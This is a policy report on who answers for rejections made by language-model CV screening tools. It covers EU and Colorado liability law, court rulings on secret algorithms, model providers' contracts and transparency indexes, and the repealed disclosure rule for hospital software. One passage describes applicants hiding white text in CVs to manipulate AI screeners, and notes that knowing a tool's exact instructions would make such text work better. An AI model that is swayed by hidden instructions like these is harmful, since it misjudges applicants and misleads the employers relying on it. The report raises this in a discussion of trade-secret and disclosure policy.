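- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

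The company can rebut each presumption. A component maker can also escape liability by showing that the defect came from the finished product's design or from its manufacturer's instructions. A lawsuit under the Directive therefore gives each company a reason to demand records that the other would rather not produce. The model provider will want to see how the vendor prompted the model, and the vendor will want the provider's test results.

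### Why the rejected applicant is left out

None of this helps the payroll applicant. The Directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Lost wages count only if they result from one of these, for example when an injured patient can't work, so a missed job alone doesn't qualify. Under one of the Directive's recitals, pure economic loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. An applicant who became clinically depressed could try to claim for that, but would have to connect the illness to a defect in the software, and most rejected applicants have no such illness.

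The EU once planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered more of these cases. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to supplement national rules on compensation for harm, including discrimination, caused by someone's fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and could have presumed that a company that refused had breached its duty of care. They could also have presumed that certain kinds of fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

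The applicant can still use discrimination law, where a court can shift the burden of proof to the employer once the facts suggest discrimination. The Court of Justice considered a very similar complaint in its 2012 *Meister* judgment. Galina Meister, an engineer of Russian origin, had a Russian degree that Germany recognised as equivalent to a German one. She applied twice to a German company, which rejected her without an interview or a reason. The Court found that she had no right to learn whom the company had hired, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to give her any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. This puts some pressure on the employer to explain a rejection, but none directly on the vendor or the model provider.

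Article 82 of the GDPR also lets a person claim compensation from either a controller or a processor for financial or other harm caused by a breach of the Regulation. A processor pays only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. A model provider would not obviously have done either if its model marked down a foreign diploma while following the vendor's instructions.

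### How Colorado divides the blame

Colorado's new law, whose documentation duties start in January 2027, gives individuals no new right to sue. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) explains that the attorney general enforces the law, and until 2030 must first give companies sixty days to correct a violation where that seems possible. A rejected applicant has to sue under the state's existing discrimination laws. The court then decides how much of the fault lies with the system's developers and how much with its deployers. A developer is liable only if its technology materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer had intended, marketed, documented or agreed to.

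Colorado's law also restricts how the companies can shift the cost between them. Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 60% at fault and the employer 40%. If the employer had promised in a contract to cover any such award, that promise would be void for the vendor's share. The vendor would owe $60,000, though it could still claim on its insurance. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* quotes the statute as calling such terms contrary to public policy.

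Chang would leave these promises in place. In Chang's account, the law should hold liable the company that effectively makes the decision, then let commercial parties negotiate who bears the cost. That is reasonable between two large companies. Colorado's rule is better for a small employer that has to accept the vendor's standard terms, because the employer has no real chance to negotiate and a vendor that never pays has less reason to look for faults.

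The rule may have little effect on the model provider because the ban refers to contracts between a developer and a deployer. The vendor may not count as a deployer when it signs with the provider, and the provider, as described earlier, may not count as a developer.

### What model providers' contracts say

Providers allow their models to be used in hiring, with conditions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, credit, insurance and essential government services, without human review. Google's policy of December 2024 requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights in areas such as employment. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 lists CV screening as a high-risk use that needs review by a qualified professional, and requires customers to disclose that they use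 AI. Anthropic has said that these requirements apply where its model's output reaches consumers, and not between businesses. A vendor that sells scores to employers could therefore argue that the requirements don't apply to it.

If the payroll product rejects everyone below 60 without a recruiter reviewing them, the vendor has probably broken the OpenAI and Google policies. That helps the provider far more than the applicant, because the provider can say that nobody was supposed to use its model this way. This is a defence under Colorado's law and a good argument elsewhere.

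The commercial terms are narrower than the policies. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms generally cap the provider's liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the vendor sends 200,000 CVs a year through a model at one cent each, it pays $2,000 a year and could recover at most about that much for a fault in the model, whether the fault denied a job to one applicant or ten thousand. Large customers may be able to negotiate a higher cap.

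Both companies also promise to defend business customers against certain intellectual property claims by outsiders, such as a claim that the model's output infringes a copyright, but not against claims that the output was discriminatory. Customers, in turn, promise to cover the provider for certain claims arising from their own data or misuse of the service. A vendor that loses a discrimination case because of a fault in the model would therefore pay nearly all of the cost.

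These terms bind only the companies that signed them. The applicant can still sue the model provider for any amount if some law allows the claim, and the Product Liability Directive bars companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. The caps matter most when the applicant can sue only the employer or the vendor, as in hiring, and that company then tries to recover its loss from the provider.

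### Whether liability brings out information or discourages records

A vendor that expects to pay for a fault has a reason to look for it and to question its suppliers. It also has a reason not to create evidence, since a test that reveals a problem can be used in court to show that the vendor knew about it.

*Mobley* has produced information that a single applicant could hardly have obtained. In July 2025 Lin allowed Workday to exclude an employer from the age collective only by showing that the employer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used them to screen anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the November filings show that 112 employers had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. They also show that two different companies built the features and trained them on different data.

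The same filings show how missing information helps a defendant. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the age collective, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from the lawsuit doesn't include it. Employers have a good reason not to ask applicants their age, and nothing suggests that anyone left it out to defeat a lawsuit. But an applicant who has to prove the effect of a score still loses when nobody kept the necessary data.

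Some companies deliberately avoid keeping records. The Axon manager who explained why the company's police-report tool kept no drafts was worried about disclosure. In August 2024, ruling in the US government's antitrust case over Google Search, Judge Amit Mehta criticised "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". For years, Google had deleted employees' internal chats after 24 hours unless someone chose to keep them. The case was not about AI or injured individuals, but Google is now a leading model provider.

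In a more hopeful example from medicine, the University of Michigan's hospitals began in 2001 to tell patients about errors and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling across the state. The hospitals also insured themselves and usually took responsibility for their own doctors, so they gained little by blaming anyone else. A vendor and a model provider would find it much harder to be open, because each hopes the other will pay.

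The effect of liability on records seems to depend mainly on who loses when a record is missing. If the injured person must prove everything from the company's files, the company is safer keeping few records. The Product Liability Directive partly reverses this by presuming a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, but courts will have to decide how to treat evidence the company never recorded. Colorado's law creates mixed incentives. A developer that gave deployers the required documents can still have those deployers cover its losses from uses it never intended, which gives it a reason to write the documents. But the law doesn't apply to a component maker with no actual knowledge that its model is in a hiring product, which gives it a reason not to ask customers what they are building.

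The law could let a court presume that the diploma lowered the payroll applicant's score if the vendor couldn't produce the fields it had extracted, or if the model provider couldn't confirm which version had run. The companies could rebut the presumption by rerunning the application with a local diploma and showing that the score didn't rise. This would give both companies a reason to keep the extracted fields and the old model version.

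## The view that disclosure should be limited, and how courts have ruled on trade secrets

A vendor that must disclose its instructions, test results and data sources may reasonably ask who else will read them. Supporters of limits accept that a rejected applicant deserves an answer, but they don't want it to include anything a competitor could copy or an applicant could exploit. They also don't think a company should have to provide information it never had.

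### What disclosure can cost

The payroll vendor's most valuable secret may be the instructions that its product sends to the language model with each CV. Its engineers might spend a year refining these few pages of plain English, and a rival could copy them in an afternoon. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A vendor that gave its instructions to every rejected applicant who asked would soon lose that protection.

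Disclosure can also help people manipulate a system. Some applicants already hide white text on the white pages of their CVs to influence screening software. The recruitment company ManpowerGroup told the *New York Times* in 2025 that it was finding hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year. Someone who knew the software's exact instructions could write hidden text that worked better. That is a good reason to keep the wording of the instructions secret, but only a weak one for hiding the criteria. If an employer says that a job requires a bookkeeping qualification, applicants without one can respond only by getting it or by lying, and they could lie even if the employer hadn't disclosed the requirement.

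Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, warns that people could use disclosed scores to work out a model's logic. The risk depends on the model. A simple formula that weighs ten facts about a borrower has about eleven unknown numbers. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that eleven well-chosen queries can recover a common formula of this kind if the service returns precise probabilities. A language model has billions of such numbers, so telling the payroll applicant their single rounded score of 41 reveals almost nothing about how the model works.

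The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), in *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input*, argued that large companies could absorb the cost of Colorado's new law, while small ones might have to abandon AI tools or leave the state. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the law does not exempt small organisations and also covers nonprofits. By contrast, California's rules apply only to businesses that pass one of three thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. CCIA adds that differing state rules would fragment compliance.

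Nobody has shown how large the burden is. Crenshaw complains that Colorado published no estimate of the costs, but the Chamber's July comments didn't include one either. Any limit on disclosure would also affect small firms both as vendors and as buyers. If a thirty-person employer buys screening software from a vendor that may withhold information, the employer has to find another way to answer the applicant. It would be cheaper for the vendor to prepare the information once for all its customers.

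Limits on disclosure make the most sense for the model provider, which can't foresee every use of its model. The Chamber proposes that the developer of a general-purpose tool should not be held responsible for a customer's use if it disclosed the tool's capabilities and limitations and did not design or market it for that kind of decision. This rule would fairly excuse the provider from knowing how often its model misjudges payroll clerks, but it would not justify withholding which version ran or whether a safety filter altered the text, because the provider can report both without knowing how the customer uses the model.

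### Colorado's dispute over naming data sources

Colorado's Act lets a rejected applicant ask for the types, categories and sources of the personal data behind a decision. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules would have required the employer to name each source, such as a data broker, a school or a former employer. If the data came through a broker, the employer would also have had to name the original source.

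According to Crenshaw, the October draft keeps this requirement and presumes that a deployer knows where its vendor's information came from, including a data broker's own sources. The Chamber wants the Department to drop this presumption.

Suppose the payroll vendor buys employment histories from a broker, and the applicant's history includes a dismissal from their last job that never happened. The table shows how the October draft and the Chamber's proposals would apply to that mistake.

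| Subject | October draft | Chamber's proposal | What the applicant would learn under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of data | Name each one | Give categories, such as "public records" | That the data came from some commercial database |
| Sources behind the vendor | Presume that the employer knows them | At minimum, require only the source that supplied the employer directly | Perhaps the vendor's name, but not the broker's |
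| The score | Disclose it on request | Disclose the categories of data behind it | That the product used their employment history, but not that it scored them 41 |
| Data the employer doesn't hold | List every third party that holds it, within 15 days | List only the employer's direct supplier, within 45 days | Whom the employer bought from |

The applicant needs the broker's name to get the file corrected at its source, and none of these proposals would supply it.

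Crenshaw argues that the Act would not need to mention categories if it required employers to name every source. This is unconvincing because the Act refers to categories of data, and an applicant can't tell from a broker's name whether the broker supplied a credit record or an employment history. Still, the Act doesn't expressly require names, so the Department could have chosen either reading.

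The Chamber has a better case against the presumption, since a rule can't give an employer information that its vendor never disclosed. Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, notes that organisations may need explanations of individual decisions and records of where each piece of data came from, and that vendors currently provide neither. A vendor's standard assurance that it collected the data lawfully doesn't identify the source.

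The presumption would at least give employers a reason to reject products whose vendors refuse to name their sources. A small employer may lack the bargaining power to insist on disclosure, so a direct duty on the vendor would work better. Ogletree Deakins, another employment law firm, reports that the attorney general asked for views on whether vendors should have to help deployers answer requests for personal data and for corrections.

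### The reply from consumer groups

In July, EPIC, a privacy research centre in Washington, joined Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in answering the complaint about burdens (*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America*, 2026). The three groups pointed out that legislators had already amended the law heavily to ease the burden on business, and argued that the remaining rights should be read broadly. They wrote that without specific information, a person has to prove both that a system affected them and how. They also argued that people can't use their right to correct data if they never see the particular data the system used.

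Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which summarises a comment the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on the October draft, gives the example of a job applicant. An applicant who is told only that the employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. If the employer says its records show four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, the applicant can dispute the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it.

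The consumer groups also want notices to state the relevance and weight of each personal characteristic. An employer that uses a points system could do this easily, but the payroll vendor has no list of weights to give. For this product, the actual data and the score would be more useful to the applicant.

Both sides dislike the October draft. On 26 October EPIC and its partners filed further comments, and EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The Chamber filed its objections the same day, including one to the presumption that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this would cover a recruiter who independently reached the same conclusion as the software. It would, but the employer could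 rebut the presumption with evidence from the time, such as notes showing that the recruiter had reviewed the application independently.

The August draft took a middle position on trade secrets. A vendor could withhold only trade secrets and information that another law protects. If it did, it had to cite its legal grounds and still give the employer enough information to satisfy the Act, in a form that did not reveal the secret. The employer had to tell the applicant if it withheld anything for this reason. The draft's weakness was that no independent party would routinely check whether the secret was genuine.

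Under the draft, ignorance was not a defence. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could not use a tool whose vendor can't give the main reasons for an individual output.

### No sign of final rules by early December

Colorado does not appear to have issued final rules as of early December 2026. The Attorney General's office must adopt them before 1 January 2027, and written comments were due by 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan described California's regulations as final but relied on the Act itself for Colorado's requirements.

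Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* adds that the Act starts on 1 January only if the attorney general has completed the rules by then. The Chamber has asked for at least twelve months between publication and compliance. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology, banking and other business groups. The Department has said it will focus first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw notes that this promise doesn't bind it.

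### The Houston teachers who couldn't check their scores

Courts heard cases about secret scoring systems for several years before Colorado wrote its rules. In 2012, Houston's school district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Part of the rating came from the software company SAS, which used test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to students' progress. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets and did not disclose them even to the district.

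The teachers' union sued. The district couldn't show a teacher that a score was right, because it never checked the scores itself. It also admitted that it would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong. Changing one teacher's data meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score.

In May 2017 the federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the state takes something from a person. He did not order SAS to reveal its method, writing that if a public agency's secret algorithm violates due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the scores could not be verified.

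The case settled, so no court finally decided whether the district had violated the teachers' rights. The ruling also depended on the teachers' legal interest in jobs they already held. A rejected applicant usually has no such interest, so the teachers' argument would not help the payroll applicant even against a public employer in the United States.

### An Italian hiring algorithm that nobody could explain

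After a 2015 school reform, Italy's education ministry used software to assign newly hired teachers to posts across the country. Teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces and ignored their preferences, although suitable posts were available. The ministry couldn't clearly explain to them how the software had allocated the posts.

The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers in April 2019. It accepted that public bodies may automate decisions, but treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that citizens must be able to know and judges must be able to review. The ministry had to provide the technical formula and translate it into the legal rule it applied. The court held that being unable to understand how the software had assigned the posts was itself a defect that invalidated the procedure.

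In a second case that December, the Council held that companies that supply tools for the exercise of public power accept the consequences for transparency and can't rely on commercial confidentiality to avoid them. This is the strictest of the rulings on suppliers, but it applies to public administration, and a private employer hiring a payroll clerk is not exercising public power.

### A police force that couldn't rule out bias

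South Wales Police used live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged its use on two occasions in Cardiff. The Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges in August 2020 on three grounds. One concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their actions may affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups.

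The force couldn't say whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. The software's supplier, NEC, said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but it would not release the details. The force had looked for bias in the software's alerts, but it had automatically deleted the data on people who didn't trigger one, so it couldn't compare the people the software flagged with everyone it scanned.

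The Court called NEC's wish for confidentiality understandable, but held that it did "not enable a public authority to discharge its own, non-delegable, duty". The force had to take reasonable steps to find out for itself whether the software was biased. The Court did not find that the software was biased or order NEC to disclose anything. Private employers don't have this duty, but a council that bought the payroll product would, so it could not rely on the vendor's assurance that its scores were fair.

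### How *Dun & Bradstreet* handles a disputed secret

The European ruling most relevant to the payroll employer concerns an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the assessment. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its assessment, and the company withheld part of the answer, citing trade secrecy. An Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR. Another court, asked to enforce that decision, then asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose.

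In February 2025 the Court set out what a controller must do when someone exercises the right to an explanation in Article 15:

1. The controller explains the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how.
2. It keeps the explanation short and intelligible. Sending the algorithm is not enough, and CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) adds that a detailed account of every step isn't either. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result.
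3. If part of the answer contains a trade secret or someone else's protected data, the controller looks for a way to explain the decision without revealing it.
4. If the dispute remains, the controller gives the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court.
5. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case.

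Suppose the payroll vendor instructs the model to treat employment gaps of more than a year as a risk. The employer could tell the applicant about that criterion without sending the full instructions. If the applicant suspected the employer had left something out, a regulator could read the instructions in confidence and decide what else to disclose. This is better than publishing the instructions in full or trusting the vendor's account of them, because it protects the vendor from competitors and the applicant from false claims that information must stay secret.

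CMS points out that the Court's ruling does not specify how much information a company must send to the authority or how the authority must protect it. This could discourage companies from claiming secrecy. That might benefit the applicant, because a company's safest course would be to write an explanation good enough that nobody asks to see the trade secret.

### When the employer doesn't have the answer

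Dun & Bradstreet could describe its method because it had made the assessment itself. The payroll employer, however, bought a product that uses another company's model. If that product rejects applicants automatically, the employer must provide the same explanation, and the ruling has no exception for controllers that buy their systems. In *SCHUFA*, the Court avoided part of this problem by placing the duty on the company that produced the score, but the payroll vendor may be only a processor.

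Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the employer's contract with a processor must require the processor to help with such requests as far as possible. A processor that hires another processor must pass on the same duties, so if the vendor is the employer's processor and the model provider is the vendor's, the duty to help should reach the model provider too. Data protection authorities can also order processors to provide information, so a vendor can't hide a secret from the regulator just by keeping it from the employer. CMS advises organisations that buy automated systems to reassess what their contracts require of vendors.

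If nobody knows why the model gave the application 41, these duties don't help, and a court has no secret to weigh. The Court of Justice has not ruled on that situation, but the natural reading of its judgment is that the employer would be in breach, because it must describe what it actually did. The earlier Austrian decision supports this reading, since that court criticised Dun & Bradstreet for failing, at the very least, to explain adequately why it couldn't provide the information. The employer could run altered applications to see what changes the score, or ask a recruiter to make a new decision without using it.

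Regulators have started to enforce the duty to explain. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining automated rejections of credit card applications from people with good credit. CMS reports that on the day of the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against a Swedish bank for refusing to reveal how it calculated a mortgage rate. CMS also notes that a national court had referred questions about Article 86 of the AI Act to the Court of Justice. The answers could show whether the Court will treat trade secrets the same way under that article.

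### BOSCO and access to the code

Spain discounts electricity bills for some people, such as those with low incomes. A government program called BOSCO checks whether applicants qualify. Civio, an open-government campaign group, found that BOSCO was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the program's source code in 2018. The government offered some technical information but refused to release the code, citing intellectual property and security. Two courts upheld the refusal.

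In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. The Court reasoned that citizens must be able to check programs that decide their social rights. It gave intellectual property less weight because the state owned the program and had no business to protect. The Court also rejected the claim that secrecy was necessary for security, noting that outside examination can help find weaknesses.

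The same Court might have weighed the interests differently if a private vendor had owned the code and sold it to other customers. Civio also relied on Spain's transparency law, which gives people access to information that public bodies hold. A job applicant could not use that law to obtain a private employer's screening software.

### From fixed formulas to language models

A programmer who reads BOSCO's code can find a wrongly written eligibility rule. The payroll product is harder to examine because it contains two kinds of secret. The vendor's instructions, parser code and cut-off are readable, and an error or unfair criterion in them might explain the rejection. The model's weights are billions of numbers, and sending them to an applicant would expose the model provider's main asset while revealing almost nothing about the score of 41. A court that applied *Dun & Bradstreet* to this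 product should therefore look first at the vendor's instructions. A public body could also translate those instructions, but not the weights, into a rule, as Italy's Council of State requires.

Houston's problem with corrections would mostly disappear, because rescoring one CV costs about a cent and leaves the other applicants' scores unchanged, though it may change their ranking. But a language model's scores vary between runs, so a reviewer can't verify a score of 41 just by running the model again.

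The lesson of *Bridges* applies most directly, because facial recognition software also learns from examples and its inner workings are hard to understand. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested NEC's software for South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police by measuring its results on volunteers. It found no significant differences between ethnic groups at the setting the forces used, but at lower settings the software produced more false alerts for Black people. The test gave the forces useful evidence about bias without requiring them to publish NEC's training data. It also showed them that fairness depended partly on a setting they controlled, as it may for an employer that chooses its own cut-off score.

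Only *Dun & Bradstreet* clearly binds a private employer, since the Houston, Italian, *Bridges* and BOSCO rulings all concern public bodies. But it is limited to solely automated decisions, so it would not help an applicant whose recruiter had weighed the score carefully.

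## Whether the documentation reaches deployers and is of use

The case for standard documentation depends on model providers writing and delivering the documents, and on recipients being able to use them. Researchers have measured fairly well what providers publish, but they know much less about what customers receive, and hardly anything about whether it helps an employer answer a complaint.

### How the Transparency Index scores companies

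The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities started in 2023, gives companies points for what they disclose about their flagship model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources behind the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December.

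The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their reports, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they used the reports to publish information for the first time.

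Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives companies an average score of 41, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Some of the fall since 2024 came from changes to the scoring. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The researchers had also become stricter, and no longer gave a point for revealing that a language model is capable of "text generation". But companies also withdrew some information. Of the companies the researchers approached, 74% agreed to submit reports in 2024 and only 30% in 2025. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points. Mistral lost 37 and Meta 29, while IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score so far.

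### What a deployer could learn from public disclosures

Most of the 100 indicators, such as how much water a provider used to train its model, have little bearing on a complaint. The table shows the results for the indicators that matter more.

| What a vendor or employer would want to know | How many of the 13 companies disclosed it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| How well the model did on tests of ability | 12, but only AI21 Labs and IBM gave the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests |
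| Whether the test material overlapped with the training data | None |
| How the model did on tests of risk, published at release | 4: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI |
| Whether the safeguards work | 3: Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI |
| What has changed in the model | All 13 publish a change log |
| How the company numbers and retires versions | At most 7; Amazon and Meta are among those that did not |
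| How someone harmed by the model can seek redress | Not scored |

The 2023 edition had an indicator for whether companies disclosed any way for users to seek redress for harm, and none disclosed much about this. The indicator concerned users of the model, so it didn't cover the payroll applicant, who never used it. The 2025 edition has no such indicator.

The model's limitations no longer have their own category either, because the 2025 edition counts them under risks. Other evidence suggests that developers often leave them out. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and found that developers filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation much less often than the section on training. Many of those developers were hobbyists or academics, so large companies may fill in these sections more often.

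IBM's report shows that even a full disclosure can contain little information about an individual decision. It gives IBM's Granite model 0.85 for discrimination (higher is better) on a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers. A model could refuse every request to insult foreigners and still mark down foreign diplomas. The results that Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, although the Index assessed Granite 3.3.

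Amazon disclosed less about how it handles new model versions in 2025 than it had in 2024. In 2024 it said that new versions of its Titan models might perform differently for customers, and that it would notify them and give them time to move from the old version. In 2025 it reported that it did not publicly disclose how it handled versions of its newer Nova models, though its cloud service labels each model with a stage in its life cycle. A payroll vendor could plan its testing around the notice promised in 2024, but the 2025 report gives it no similar basis for planning.

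### Published documents and private ones

The Index measures what companies tell the public, so a provider with a low score may still send its business customers detailed test results under a confidentiality agreement. One company declined to take part because it considered this kind of public disclosure inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses.

The results don't support that reasoning. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) scored more than twice as high on average as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more because they take on some of the model's risks. If so, a company that answers such demands in public probably answers them in private too. But the payroll vendor may well be using a model from OpenAI or Google, which scored 35 and 41. Nobody outside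 those companies and their customers knows what else they give their customers.

The scores can also overstate what a customer would learn. Under the 2025 rules, a company could earn a point by explaining that it lacked a piece of information and naming the company that had it. This is fair to the company and tells the customer whom to ask, but the customer still doesn't have the information.

### The Partnership on AI's review

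Providers also lack information that deployers have. IBM and Writer reported to the Index that they knew little about how much customers used their models, or for what. If a fault appears only in hiring and no vendor has reported it, the provider can hardly warn hiring vendors about it.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016, studies this side of the problem. According to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, its 2026 review covered 13 model providers. Nine of them were also in the Index, and the others were the Allen Institute for AI, Cohere, Microsoft and Stability AI. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see whether providers had improved in four practices:

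- sharing information about how people use their models;
- enabling and sharing research on the models' effects on society;
- reporting incidents and breaches of their policies;
- sharing feedback from users.

They divided the practices into 19 specific activities and found that a few leading organisations were working out what to share and how, while the rest were slow to follow. The public now knows more about how people use the models and how they may affect jobs, but not about how often harms and serious incidents occur.

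This review also relied on public documents, and none of the four practices involves telling a customer how a model performs at the customer's own task. The review matters to the payroll case mainly because it shows that data on harm is missing. If nobody counts wrongful rejections, a provider can truthfully write that it knows of no problem with hiring. The Partnership's first report, Tanjaya and Pratt's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, listed poor incentives and the lack of common standards among the obstacles and suggested that policymakers consider where rules are needed.

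### Sixteen months of Article 53

Article 53 of the EU AI Act already requires model providers to give system providers the items in Annex XII, whether or not they publish them. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. A vendor that built its product on an older model may therefore have no right to the documents yet. Until August 2026, the Commission could not fine a provider for breaking the rule.

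Neither the Commission nor the large commercial providers appear to have published figures on how many system providers have received the documents or how complete those documents were. No Commission decision about missing Annex XII documents appears to be public either. The group of Swiss institutions behind Apertus, an open model released in September 2025, is one of the few providers to have published its AI Act documents, which it posted alongside the model. A publicly funded project with an open model has few secrets to protect, so this is weak evidence of what a commercial provider sends.

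The lack of public complaints doesn't show that vendors are satisfied. Article 89 lets a system provider complain to the AI Office about a model provider, but a small vendor may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on. It may also not want the documents yet, since most of its own duties don't begin until December 2027. An employer that only bought the finished product can't complain under Article 89.

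The Index provides some indirect evidence. Seven of its 13 companies signed the whole Code of Practice, which commits them to the Model Documentation Form. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it made no such commitment. Including xAI, signatories scored 11 points higher on average than the others, but without IBM the gap shrinks to about four points. Mistral signed the whole Code and scored 18. Wan and colleagues think the Code came out too late to affect the 2025 scores, and they expect the law to improve public disclosure mainly about training data. That would help a newspaper whose articles a provider had copied more than it would help the payroll applicant.

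### Thirty-one facts about hospital software

American health care has come closer to a real test of compulsory documentation. Hospitals use predictive tools to warn staff, for example, that a patient may be developing sepsis or may soon be readmitted. Many of these tools come with the hospital's electronic record system. From January 2025, ONC, the federal office that certifies these record systems, required their developers to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied. Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, so the rule reached almost all of them.

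According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these facts included who developed and funded the tool, its intended uses, the uses it was not suitable for, what data the developer trained and tested it on, and whether the tool used particular demographic data. Users had to be able to find a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post about the rule, says the list also covered how the developer had validated the tool, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. A hospital was therefore entitled to the performance results that Annex XII leaves out, although developers could mark some items as unavailable, including results from tests on outside data.

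Hospitals might want this information because the documentation available before the rule could be incomplete. In 2022 Jonathan Lu and colleagues compared the documents for 12 predictive models from Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, with the items that published guidelines recommend reporting. Each model's documents covered 31% to 47% of the relevant items, and information about fairness and reliability was often missing.

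Another study shows why a hospital can't rely on a developer's results alone. Epic had reported that its sepsis model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a common measure of accuracy, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where it scored 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic's figures may have been accurate for the hospitals where it got them. A payroll vendor's published accuracy could mislead an employer in the same way if the employer's applicants differ from those in the vendor's tests.

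### Why the government repealed the rule

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed in December 2025 to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and to "fully remove" the model cards, its name for the lists of facts. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC significantly scaled back its plans in the final rule of October 2026, which removed 14 criteria. But the rule still abolished the model cards and, as Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, ended developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools and keep that work up to date. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, so the 31 facts will have been compulsory for just under two years.

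According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The government expects to save $1.55 billion from the whole package of deregulation, but that figure doesn't show what the model cards cost.

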